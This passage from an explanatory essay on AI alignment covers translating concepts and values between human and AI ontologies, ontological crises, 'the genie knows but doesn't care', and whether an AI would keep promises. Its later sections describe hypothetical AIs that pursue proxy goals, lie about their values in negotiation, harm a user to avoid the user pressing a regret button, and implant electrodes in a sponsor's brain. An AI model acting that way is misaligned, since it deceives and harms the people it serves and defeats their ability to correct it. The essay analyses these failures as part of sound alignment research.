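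2. Strengthen a pairing if its two members have similar distances to other concepts that already seem to match. If "Katze" is as far from "Hund" as "cat" is from "dog", and "Hund" seems to match "dog", that supports matching "Katze" with "cat". Two distances d and d′ count as similar to the degree e^(−|d − d′|), which is 1 when they are equal.
3. Weaken a pairing if either member matches something else strongly.
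4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and accept the pairings whose strength exceeds 0.55.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested this on artificial concepts, random points on a plane. They copied the points, moved each copy slightly, and had the algorithm match copies to originals. The algorithm did better with more concepts, because each extra concept adds another distance that helps to identify all the others. With noise of 0.3%, it matched every concept in fewer than half of the systems with three concepts, in 74% of those with five and in 92% of those with fifteen.

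Giving the algorithm one correct pairing also helped it match other concepts. In systems of fifteen concepts with twice as much noise, it matched 31% of the concepts unaided. If the hint had helped only with that pair, this would have risen to at most 36%, but it rose far more because each correct match made others easier to find. This is encouraging for people and an AI, who could agree on "1,000 years" or "electron" and use those matches to find others.

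The ABSURDIST algorithm could also leave a concept unmatched. In one example, Joan and John share three concepts, but only Joan has "truffle" and only John has "morel". The algorithm paired the three shared concepts and left "truffle" and "morel" unmatched, so in a favourable case it can show that a translation is missing.

Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledged that their algorithm doesn't connect concepts to the world. It could match Joan's concept to John's without revealing that either is about mushrooms. It also tolerates very little noise, and people's judgements of similarity vary widely, as the experiment with ten animals showed. Symmetry is also a problem. If four concepts sat at the corners of a square, the distances between them could not show which was which, and two speakers could swap left and right indefinitely, like the alien in Juba and Sudan's example.

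Modern networks have thousands of such relations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn passages of text into embeddings. They built vec2vec, which learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's. They trained it on a million embeddings from each model, using different passages for each, so no text appeared in both sets.

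The translator is trained to meet several requirements at once. A second network tries to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator improves until that network no longer can. An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. Passages that were close together before translation should stay close together. For one pair of models, the full method picked out the right embedding 91% of the time, but this fell to zero when the researchers removed any one of these requirements.

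On new passages similar to its training data, vec2vec matched 82% to 100% of translated embeddings to the correct one out of about 8,000. Without translation, embeddings from models with different underlying networks gave essentially no correct matches. Embeddings from the three models with the same underlying network already matched almost perfectly, so the result is most informative about the other pairs. The translations also preserved some of the text's content, since existing tools recovered some information, including names, dates and lunch orders, from the translated embeddings of up to 80% of company emails.

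Translation was harder with CLIP, a model trained partly on images. The share of correct matches ranged from 0 to 72%, depending on the other model and the direction of translation. This fits the finding that models agree in detail mainly when trained on the same kind of data.

Jha and colleagues show that one model's internal representations can sometimes be translated into another's from their structure alone, without matched examples. But the models in their experiments learned from human writing, and each embedding represents a whole passage. Matching two passages about noise at night doesn't establish that the models would apply "disturb" to the same new cases.

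### Where models and people sort things differently

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a study in which researchers at Google DeepMind showed people and vision models three pictures and had them choose the odd one out. From a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both chose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as background colour and texture.

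Many kinds of vision model made this sort of mistake. A model can identify hundreds of makes of car and still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large metal vehicles. Vision and language models showed the reverse pattern when compared with each other, agreeing on the broad categories but differing in the detail.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They had millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained directly on them would fit those pictures too closely and lose much of what it had learned, so the researchers took three steps instead.

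1. They kept a strong vision model fixed and trained a small extra component on the human choices. This gave them a "teacher" that predicts what people would choose.
2. The teacher made millions of odd-one-out choices about a million other pictures. The researchers called this new collection AligNet.
3. They trained other models on the teacher's choices.

Afterwards the models' internal maps were more like human categories. For example, two dogs were closer together, and an owl and a truck were further apart. The models' answers matched people's substantially more often, including on a new set of odd-one-out problems. The models were also least certain about the choices that took people longest, and they became better at learning a category from a single picture. Lampinen and Greff give no overall figure for how much of the gap remains, and say more work is needed.

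The training changed how the models arrange concepts as well as how well they predict people's answers, so it is a small example of moving a native concept towards the human one. But the method depends on the teacher's guesses, because nobody asked people about most of the million pictures. Where the teacher misjudged what people would say, the other models learned the mistake. Researchers can check for such mistakes about animals and furniture by collecting more human choices, but they can't do this for a kind of being that doesn't exist yet.

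### Concepts that people lack

A model may also rely on a concept that people don't have. One sign would be that familiar concepts stop behaving as people expect. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with somebody who believes the Earth is flat and expects the distance to the South Pole to grow whenever the distance to the North Pole shrinks. But a traveller who goes down into the ocean gets closer to both poles. The two distances seem to contradict each other because the flat-earther lacks the concept of depth.

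Three concepts are frustrated if the product of their pairwise signs is negative. The sign for a pair is + if the two concepts tend to rise together and − if one rises as the other falls. The two distances are opposed to each other and depth is opposed to both, so all three signs are − and their product is negative.

To look for this in a model, the researchers compare a network that has to reach its answers through human-chosen concepts with a list of features that an algorithm finds in a model's internal activity without human labels. They look for a feature that conflicts with a pair of human concepts, and give more weight to differences that affect the answer. In 600 artificial datasets, the network limited to human concepts was less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with them. A network without that limit did equally well whether the hidden concept conflicted with the human ones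 or reinforced them.

They also tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in news headlines and distinguishing gulls from terns. For the sarcasm task, the researchers let the network use positive and negative sentiment but withheld a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. Positive and negative sentiment are opposed, but both tend to rise with intensity, so the product is again negative. In both tasks, the measure of frustration fell when the researchers supplied the missing concept.

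That evidence is weak, because the difference was only just significant in each task (p = 0.0488) and people already had all the withheld concepts. Parisini and colleagues have shown that a gap in a list of concepts can have a measurable effect, but they haven't yet used that effect to find a concept that was new to everybody.

The chess program AlphaZero is a good place to look for concepts that humans lack, because it learned by playing against itself and never studied human games. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

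1. They collected positions in which AlphaZero preferred one continuation to another, and recorded the network's internal activity along both.
2. They looked for a weighted combination of that activity that was higher on the preferred line than on the rejected one. Each combination was a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether another network could learn it. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the candidate, and kept the candidate only if this version improved on other positions of the same kind.
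4. They tested whether it was new, and kept candidates that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games could.
5. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's own solutions, and then tried new puzzles.

All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. The concepts behind the moves had no names, and the players learned them from examples.

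Four people are a small sample, and some of the gain could come from practice with an unfamiliar style of puzzle. The third step also removed every concept that a weaker network couldn't pick up, so the study gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Misunderstandings are also easier to catch in chess than in the example deal, because a player who has misunderstood a concept will choose worse moves, and a strong program can point them out. If people misunderstood an AI's concept of resources, they might find out only after they had divided the universe.

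When a useful concept has no name, people usually invent one. John Hewitt and colleagues proposed doing this with language models. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, until requests containing the word produce a certain kind of answer, such as a short or flattering one. People can then use the word in new requests.

In experiments reported in 2025, researchers asked the model to explain its new words in English and checked each explanation by substituting it for the word. Some explanations made sense to people. Others contained ordinary words that seemed unrelated to the concept but had the same effect on the model. The researchers called these machine-only synonyms. The model evidently used these English words differently from its users. People already had most of the concepts in these experiments, so it is not yet known how well the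 method works for concepts they lack.

### Unfamiliar cases

Language models are a favourable case for shared concepts because they learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe disturbances, argue about who counts as human and complain about broken promises. AlphaZero had nothing like this, and the vision models that picked the cat had much less. A language model that accepted the example deal would probably start with a good idea of what most of the terms mean in ordinary situations.

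High similarity in ordinary situations can hide large failures elsewhere. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and passages from Wikipedia, then tried it on hospital records. For one pair of models, the average closeness of a translation to its target only fell from 0.83 to 0.82, but the share of translations that were closest to the correct target fell from 84% to 1%. This may be because hospital records resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, which would make the right one harder to pick out. Another pair of models still matched every record, so the failure wasn't inevitable, but nobody could have predicted it from the average closeness.

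Agreement also varies from one input to the next. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how far vision models agree about each picture, and shows that the choice of pictures can change how well vision models match language models. A similarity score therefore depends partly on the choice of inputs.

In the example deal, the AI chooses the plan for preventing advanced AI. Suppose it and the signatories would agree on whether a plan is disturbing for 99.9% of a million possible plans. They would still disagree about 1,000, and a search for the least disturbing plan could easily end on one of those. To check for this, researchers would need people's judgments of those particular plans, but existing collections of pictures and sentences contain few cases like an AI quietly arranging what a million teenagers read.

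## Carrying values from one ontology into another

Two minds can check a translation of facts by comparing their predictions, as Alice and Bob can by forecasting the next hundred flips of the bent coin, but they can't check a translation of preferences this way. Suppose Alice wants coins with a bias below 0.6. Even if Bob's forecasts are as good as hers, his tally doesn't represent bias, so it has nothing her preference could apply to.

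The clause "disturb human life as little as possible" works like Alice's preference. It ranks possible futures by what happens to people's sleep, plans and friendships, and an AI might have no variables for any of these.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats this as the main conceptual barrier to getting an AI to act on human values. It uses a simplified picture of a person as an ideal reasoner who has a model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the person wants an outcome.

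1. Most of what people value consists of latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, and they infer all of these from what they see and hear.
2. People care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago wants the friend to be happy, even if no news will ever arrive.
3. The variables belong to the person's own model, so they may correspond to nothing outside it. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, and want it to be really true. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do.

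An AI that adopts the human model of the world will inherit its mistakes and predict badly. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that matches what people care about. The pointers problem is to work out what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" should mean.

The AI can't solve this just by asking people. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some worlds, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killing in the others. The AI concludes that people mostly want to keep mass graves out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would then have to predict the consequences. Some actions might also not fit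 their model of the world at all, just as plans for genetic engineering would hardly have fit a premodern thinker's.

Watching what people do has similar limits. Their choices depend on their estimates, and don't show how much they value strangers whose lives they can't affect. An observer also has to guess goals and beliefs together. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only the delivery could equally conclude that the drone had an accurate map and wanted to block the road.

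Wentworth thinks that many human concepts correspond to patterns in the world. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise it. Natural latents are one account of when a concept has a counterpart like this.

### When an agent replaces its own ontology

An AI can face the same problem on its own when it improves its model of the world. Its goal refers to things in its old ontology and may have no definite meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

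An agent could avoid such crises if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because people want the agent to change the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings instead. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves, for one simple case, that an agent whose utility depends on a variable in its learned model has no reason to tamper with its own observations. But a goal defined in terms of the model has to be translated when the model changes.

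De Blanc's method uses a map between the two ontologies. Let O₀ be the old ontology and O₁ the new one, and let U be the utility function, which gives a number for each old state. The map φ takes each new state to an old one, and the agent then combines the two:

U: O₀ → ℝ

φ: O₁ → O₀

U∘φ: O₁ → ℝ

To value a new state, the agent uses the utility of the old state that φ assigns to it. If φ gives probabilities for several old states, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The map has to run from new to old because U is defined only for old states.

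De Blanc wanted φ to satisfy three criteria.

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on the names of their states.
2. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly.
3. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to an exact match. This is the useful case, since two models of the same reality ought to resemble each other.

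To score how well a map meets these criteria, the method uses a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be a perfect inverse. The agent translates a new state into the old ontology, uses the old model to predict what some action will do, and translates the result back. It then compares this result with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predicted sensor readings.

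The score for each comparison is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a forecast Q does when the true probabilities are P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero if the forecast is exactly right, and one bit if the forecast gave a 50% chance to something that is certain. The agent adds up all the divergences and looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

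De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the second and fourth squares to the two old middle squares, and the third to each of these with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

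The search also found several other maps that no small change would improve. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The translated utility also can't be more detailed than the original. Suppose an AI learned to rate disturbance on a ten-level scale and can later distinguish a hundred levels. If φ sends ten new levels to each old one, the AI will assign the same utility to all ten.

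### Two maps with the same score

A smaller example shows how de Blanc's method can leave a value undecided. Suppose an AI's old model contains two kinds of being, humans and machines. Its new model contains three: born humans, uploads (computer copies of people's minds) and ordinary programs. No being changes kind, and the AI's only action is to wait. It also asks each being a question. In the old model, humans give the expected answer 60% of the time and machines 40%. In the new model, the figures are 60% for born humans, 50% for uploads and 40% for programs.

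Both maps below send born humans to "human" and programs to "machine". Map A sends uploads to "human", and map B sends them to "machine". When translating back, each map splits its merged category evenly.

| Cost in bits | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of what kind a being is | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Translating the old model's answer forecasts into the new model | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Translating the new model's answer forecasts into the old model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
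| Total | 2.04 | 2.04 |

Under map A, translating a born human into the old ontology and back yields an upload half the time. In the new model, a born human always remains one, so this adds one bit to the map's error. Uploads add another bit for the same reason, and programs add none. Map B mixes up uploads and programs instead, and its error is also two bits.

Map A also predicts that uploads will give the expected answer 60% of the time, and map B predicts 40%. The true figure is 50%, and the two errors cost the same:

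0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.03

Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1 for each human it saves and 0 for each machine, and it can save either two uploads or one born human. Under map A, the uploads are together worth 2 and the born human 1, so it saves the uploads. Under map B, the uploads are worth 0, so it saves the born human.

If uploads gave the expected answer 51% of the time, map A would score better, and at 49% map B would. The lives of all uploads would then depend on a tiny difference in how they answer one question. The AI could also treat each upload as half a human. That map would forecast the answers perfectly, but its total would be about 3.2 bits, because an upload translated into the old ontology and back would usually become something else.

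The example is artificial, but the tie has a general cause. De Blanc's score measures how well a map preserves predictions, while the disagreement about uploads is partly about what matters. The first criterion also excludes the names of the states, so the score ignores anything people have said about what they mean by "human". People could add that information, but only for cases they have thought about.

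### Diamonds and nuclear physics

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They label carbon "type 6" and tell the AI to count type-6 objects bonded to four others. The AI then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model contains no type-6 objects.

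A sensible person would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep the same goal. According to Arbital, there was no known general formula for making an AI do this. Suppose the AI can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation of the evidence is a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. In effect, it would value only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, which don't exist.

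The problem can arise without new physics. Engineers think about wings when they design an aeroplane and about atoms when they do chemistry, and a realistic AI would also switch between levels of description. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a rule written for the old representation could stop working. According to Arbital, changes like this are likely to come much earlier than discoveries in physics. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers many problems of differing difficulty, and puts changes in the level of detail in one large group.

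The programmers could describe what the AI should look for, instead of listing objects, and have it search again whenever its model changes. The description might be "whatever causes pictures of diamonds" or "things bonded to four similar things". Hibbard's agents work in a similar way. However, a description may match no variable in the learned model, or several. The AI could ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it would first have to find them. If it knows programmers only as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, the same problem arises.

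A commenter on the Arbital page argued that the problem comes mainly from the diamond example, which encourages people to specify a goal inside one fixed model of the world. If an AI had learned from experience what "programmer" means, the commenter argued, the word would still refer to the same people after better physics changed the AI's beliefs about what they are made of. This argument is strong for familiar cases. Chemists still meant the same substance by "carbon" after physicists discovered the nucleus, and a language model learns most of its words from use.

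It is weaker where past use doesn't settle a case. Once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to caring about whole human minds. They then learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have similar brains but a smaller frontal cortex and no complex language. Biologists can describe all of this accurately, but the description doesn't determine how much to care about chimpanzees.

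A discussion on the Alignment Forum, *implications of automated ontology identification*, considers a similar case, a diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled. One participant asked how anyone could guarantee that an AI applies a concept safely if the concept has no true boundary. Another replied that the boundary doesn't have to cover every case, so people could leave this one unresolved. That would suit an AI that can leave a disputed object alone. But an AI that polices all computing can't leave uploads unresolved, because either allowing or forbidding them would be a decision.

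### Rescuing a value

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for these situations. If something you value turns out to consist of parts, you should keep valuing it under its new description. In the page's example, people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might decide that warmth was an illusion and despair, or they might decide that this motion is warmth and go on preferring summer to winter.

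The page accepts that both responses are consistent, so neither someone who has stopped caring about warmth nor someone who values the motion of particles has a reason to switch. The argument for rescuing the value is meant for people who are still undecided, and it relies on their finding despair the less sensible choice. It would not persuade an AI that had already given up the value.

The rule is harder to apply if the old concept combined several things. Suppose people valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as one kind of warmth. After learning how different the two are, they might keep valuing both or stop valuing one. The concept "human" also combines things that have so far occurred together, including a body, a species, memories and a capacity to suffer.

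Values can also become tied to theories that turn out to be false. Suppose someone comes to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid makes warmth good. After science refutes the theory, they could look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that instead. It seems better to return to the feeling about warmth they had before the theory and apply it to the new facts.

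Always going back would also lose a lot. The page suggests that Christian belief in the equality of souls contributed to opposition to slavery. An AI that rejected the belief and discarded every conclusion that grew out of it might discard some of the values people most want to keep. The page leaves open how much explicit moral theory an AI should preserve when it works out what somebody would want.

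### Ontological crises in people

In Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a robot looks for spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and pets, and its goal refers to them. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the inputs it needs.

Wei Dai thinks people are in a similar position. In their everyday models, they divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and treat pain as something like a label attached to a person. Physics contains no such labels. This seldom causes people trouble, because they keep their everyday ontology and values and use physics only for particular calculations, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. But Wei Dai doubts that this will work if people have huge numbers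 of copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. For example, someone who wants everybody's views to count equally would have to decide whether a person with a thousand copies gets one vote or a thousand.

Losing faith in God is probably a poor precedent for carrying values from one ontology into another. In Wei Dai's view, it removes one item from the usual ontology and leaves the self, other people and matter in place. Replacing all of these with particles is a much bigger change.

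One commenter replied that everyday concepts already refer to the real world, because a definite process leads from the world to a person's mental picture of it. If you combine this process with the person's judgement of the picture, you get a judgement about the world, whatever the world is made of. This is a good answer for ordinary people and objects, but the process includes the person's mistakes. If a lifelike robot fools Alice, the combined judgement would give the robot the value of a person. To avoid this, the AI would have to separate Alice's concept of a person from her mistakes in applying it.

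Wei Dai also raises the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. People dislike arbitrary moral rules, and evolution may have left them with values that can't be restated in terms of physics without arbitrary choices. Another commenter thought instead that far too many translations would be acceptable. These views are compatible, because in the example with uploads, two maps fit equally well, and choosing either would be arbitrary without some further reason to prefer it.

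### Stating values and wants to the other side

Alex Ray's note *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents* is about two agents who must agree on how to live together, where neither can dominate the other. Ray suggests that they begin by sharing their values, and divides this into two tasks. The first is ontology transmission, in which each agent explains its concepts to the other. The second is value assignment, in which each agent says how much it cares about the things those concepts cover.

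In the example deal, people would first explain "human" and "disturb", and then say how they rank different disturbances. They might rank ruining someone's career as much worse than waking them at night. Separating these steps is useful because an AI can fail at one without failing at the other. It may understand "career" perfectly but still underestimate how much people care about their careers, and more examples of careers won't correct that.

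But the two tasks are hard to separate for a term like "human". If people assigned a value of 1 to each human and 0 to each machine, the AI would make opposite choices under maps A and B. When the parties settle what "human" covers, they also settle part of what people value. The tasks are easier to separate for "1,000 years", whose meaning doesn't depend on what anybody cares about, and hardest for reflective concepts such as "disturb".

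The AI also has to say what it wants, because people need to know what they would be giving up. The phrase "half the universe's resources" relies on human concepts. If the AI mostly wants a physical quantity that people have no word for, it would have to explain that quantity before it could say how much it wants.

People would then have to decide how much the quantity matters to them. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) points out that goals are relative to an ontology, which suggests that people can't have a settled preference about something they have only just learned to think about. A king in 1700 who granted a merchant "whatever passes through the air above my kingdom" would have thought he was giving away only the birds. His successors would find that he had also given away air travel and radio. Similarly, people who sign away half of an unfamiliar quantity may later discover that everything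 they hoped to do depended on it.

Either side might also lie. A commenter on Ray's note pointed out that an agent can gain by misrepresenting its values so that the resulting bargain favours it. If the AI claimed to want mass very badly, people could ask what it needed the mass for and judge whether the answer made sense. That is much harder if they can learn about the thing it claims to want only from the AI. Each side could commit to a statement of its values before seeing the other's, but it might still guess what the other will say and adjust its own statement accordingly.

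Another commenter noted that many organisms live together without communicating any ontology, and that people leave most of their values unspoken when they negotiate. Such arrangements usually depend on repeated contact, which lets each side respond to what the other does. People are much less able to respond once they have released an AI that could overpower them.

### "Human" after the AI has changed

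The roughly human-level AI that signs the deal is probably as unsure about uploads as the humans who sign it. Its far more capable successor might describe minds by how they store memories, exchange information and keep to their goals, and no longer treat individual people as separate items in its model. Even if the successor feels fully bound by the promise, it would have to work out which parts of its model the word "human" covers.

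Deciding what counts as human may be easy for the first few decades, because born humans will still be clearly distinct from everything else. Uploads would be the first serious test, and the AI might decide whether they count based on a difference as small as 49% versus 51%.

In year 400, forty people might link their brains so closely that the successor's model represents them as a single mind, while the original ontology would still classify them as forty humans. If the AI has to choose between disturbing this group and disturbing ten unconnected people, it has to determine whether the group counts once or forty times.

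A map that considers only structure also makes it easier to mistake much-improved people for advanced AI. By year 700, some people's descendants may think more like an advanced AI than like the signatories. People might care greatly about the descendants' ancestry, but it would barely affect de Blanc's score unless it helped predict what the descendants do.

The successor might also reach its year-700 ontology through many smaller upgrades and translate "human" again each time. Suppose it upgrades once a decade, each upgrade changes its verdict on a random 1% of unusual beings, and no verdict changes back. After 70 upgrades, it would still give the original verdict on 0.99⁷⁰ of them, or about half. It could keep these changes from accumulating by mapping each new ontology directly to the one it had at the signing, if it kept a record of that ontology.

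It could go further and preserve a working copy of the mind that signed, then consult that copy about difficult cases. The copy's concepts would not drift, but it would understand the forty linked people only through a description that the successor would have to write in the copy's terms. The copy might also have no opinion, since it had learned nothing about linked minds before the signing.

Some changes of verdict would be legitimate. Decision theorists study how an agent should respond when it becomes aware of new possibilities or splits an old category into finer ones. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes a principle that Steele and Stefánsson proposed in 2021: a rational agent should not expect its preference rankings to change as its awareness grows. If the AI at the signing expects its successor to care less about uploads, it should already care less about them.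 It could then tell people so before they agree. The principle allows changes that the agent couldn't foresee. People might also revise their view of uploads after living with them for a century, and would not want the AI to hold them to their first opinion.

The successor's interpretation might change, and LessWrong's *ontological crisis* entry warns that such changes could go undetected until something goes wrong. Centuries of good behaviour towards ordinary people would reveal little about how the AI would treat linked minds or much-improved descendants. The entry also suggests that an AI might become completely unable to understand the world, like the coin-collecting robot, and then pose no threat. Under the deal, that would still be dangerous because the AI would stop preventing other advanced AI.

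## Understanding a term and being bound by it

Many of these difficulties might shrink as the AI becomes more capable. A superintelligence could study everything the signatories wrote, predict what they would have said about uploads or linked minds, and perhaps understand "disturb" better than any of them did. If so, the example deal would become safer as the AI improved.

1. A superintelligence can predict people extremely well.
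2. To predict them, it has to know what they mean by words such as "human" and "disturb".
3. It will therefore apply the terms of the deal as people mean them.

The second step is plausible for any AI with limited computing power, but the third doesn't follow from it. A tax lawyer may know what legislators wanted a rule to achieve and use that knowledge to design a scheme that follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. An AI that knows what people mean still needs a motive to act as they intend, and the first two steps don't show that it has one.

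MIRI's technical agenda uses contraception to make the same point. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex leads to children. People who come to understand this go on wanting what they wanted before, and they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote the best-known statement of this argument, a 2013 essay called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In its example, someone asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. The AI may have understood the wish perfectly and not cared what they meant. The person overlooks this possibility and can't explain the result, since a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody had built this one to hate them.

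Bensinger was partly answering the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI with dangerous misunderstandings, such as one that couldn't distinguish maximising human pleasure from putting everybody on a dopamine drip, would be too confused about the world to become powerful. Bensinger agrees that a powerful AI would know the difference. But an AI's model of the world can include a perfect account of human values while its goal refers to something else.

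Bensinger's main objection to the obvious remedy, making "do what we mean" the goal, is that programmers must write the goal into an early system that may be too simple to understand it. This system, which he calls the seed, later improves itself into a superintelligence, but the programmers can't use the superintelligence's understanding while they are still writing the seed. They therefore have to describe what they mean by rough signs, such as people's approval, and the superintelligence will then pursue those signs. Even if it predicts that its programmers would regret their choice, this gives it no reason to change.

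An earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, shows how badly rough signs can go wrong. It imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome scores well on a function the user has specified. As a safeguard, the device has a Regret Button, and every function gives a terrible score to outcomes in which the user presses it. But the device can also avoid that score by having a burning beam fall on the user before they reach the button. Similarly, an AI that took "disturb" to mean "cause people to complain" could avoid "disturbing" anyone by making it impossible to complain.

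### What language models changed

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argues that language models had made part of this problem look easier. MIRI's researchers had expected difficulty both in specifying a goal that captures what people want and in getting an AI to pursue it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares illustrated the first difficulty with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until it floods the room because Mickey's instruction left out everything else he cared about.

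GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett wrote, seldom made this kind of mistake. It generally did what users intended even when their words literally meant something else. When people asked it which outcomes were good, it judged them about as well as an average person. Barnett suggested that people could use such answers to specify a goal. They couldn't do that with an AI that knew what they wanted but lied about it or kept silent.

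A common reply was that MIRI had never doubted that an AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them. Barnett thought this missed the point, because he was describing the models' behaviour as well as their understanding. People score a model's responses, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that understood a request but ignored it would score badly, so training gives models some tendency to act on what people mean.

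Barnett also reads Bensinger's essay differently from many people who quote its title. In this reading, the genie pursues exactly the goal its programmers wrote but doesn't care about the intention behind it. One reader concluded that the argument covers only hand-written goals, and that the title should have said the genie *might* not care. That is a fair reading of the essay, but a similar gap can appear in a trained system, where whatever earns high scores takes the place of the hand-written goal and may differ from what the people giving the scores intended.

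Language models also weaken the objection about timing. Programmers can't consult a superintelligence before they build one, but they can now consult a system that understands ordinary English and use its judgements to train the next one. Bensinger acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science in general. Language understanding also helps with the example deal, because the AI that signs it can discuss the terms before it has the power to break them.

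A more serious difficulty is that good behaviour by a weak system is consistent with several motives. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by behaving as the sponsor would like. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which works better. The AI need not have been pretending at any stage. More training before it gained this ability would not have revealed the problem, because until then "do what the sponsor means" and "make the sponsor happy" led to the same actions.

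Barnett accepts that alignment could still become very difficult above some level of intelligence. He claims only that researchers should be more hopeful than they were, which seems reasonable. But GPT-4 took few actions of its own, so its good record is weak evidence of how an AI that polices all the world's computing would behave. Training has probably given language models some motive connected with what people mean, but their answers to ordinary requests don't show whether that motive is to do what people mean or to produce results that people approve of.

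### What an AI might mean by "promise"

The example deal relies on a different motive. An AI that keeps its word doesn't have to care about people's sleep or careers, because it protects them for the sake of the promise. In *Honorable AI*, Kaarel expects that most honourable AIs would treat people much worse if they had promised nothing, so the promise is not meant to identify AIs that are already kind. It therefore has to make up for all the values that the AI lacks, and an AI's concept of a promise may not match ours.

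The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI that understands what a promise is would almost certainly not feel bound by one the way humans can. People benefit from a reputation for keeping their word, but the benefit comes much later, and natural selection had no easy way to produce people who keep only the promises that affect their reputation. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to produce. As a result, people sometimes keep promises that bring them nothing, and a few have even chosen death over dishonour. Training shapes an AI differently and is unlikely to produce the same general dislike.

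Training an AI on examples of kept deals might still give it some preference about deals. But according to the site, this preference would probably resemble honour only as much as ice cream resembles the foods that helped our ancestors have children. For example, an AI that valued the number of fulfilled agreements might make trillions of trivial ones with copies of itself. It could then regard the deal with humanity as a single agreement that requires giving up half the universe.

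A less bizarre mismatch concerns who can receive a promise. The site compares the AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works, and cheats everyone else. MIRI researchers studied a precise version of this with programs that can read each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots will cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Agents like these can make binding deals, but only when the parties can read each other's minds.

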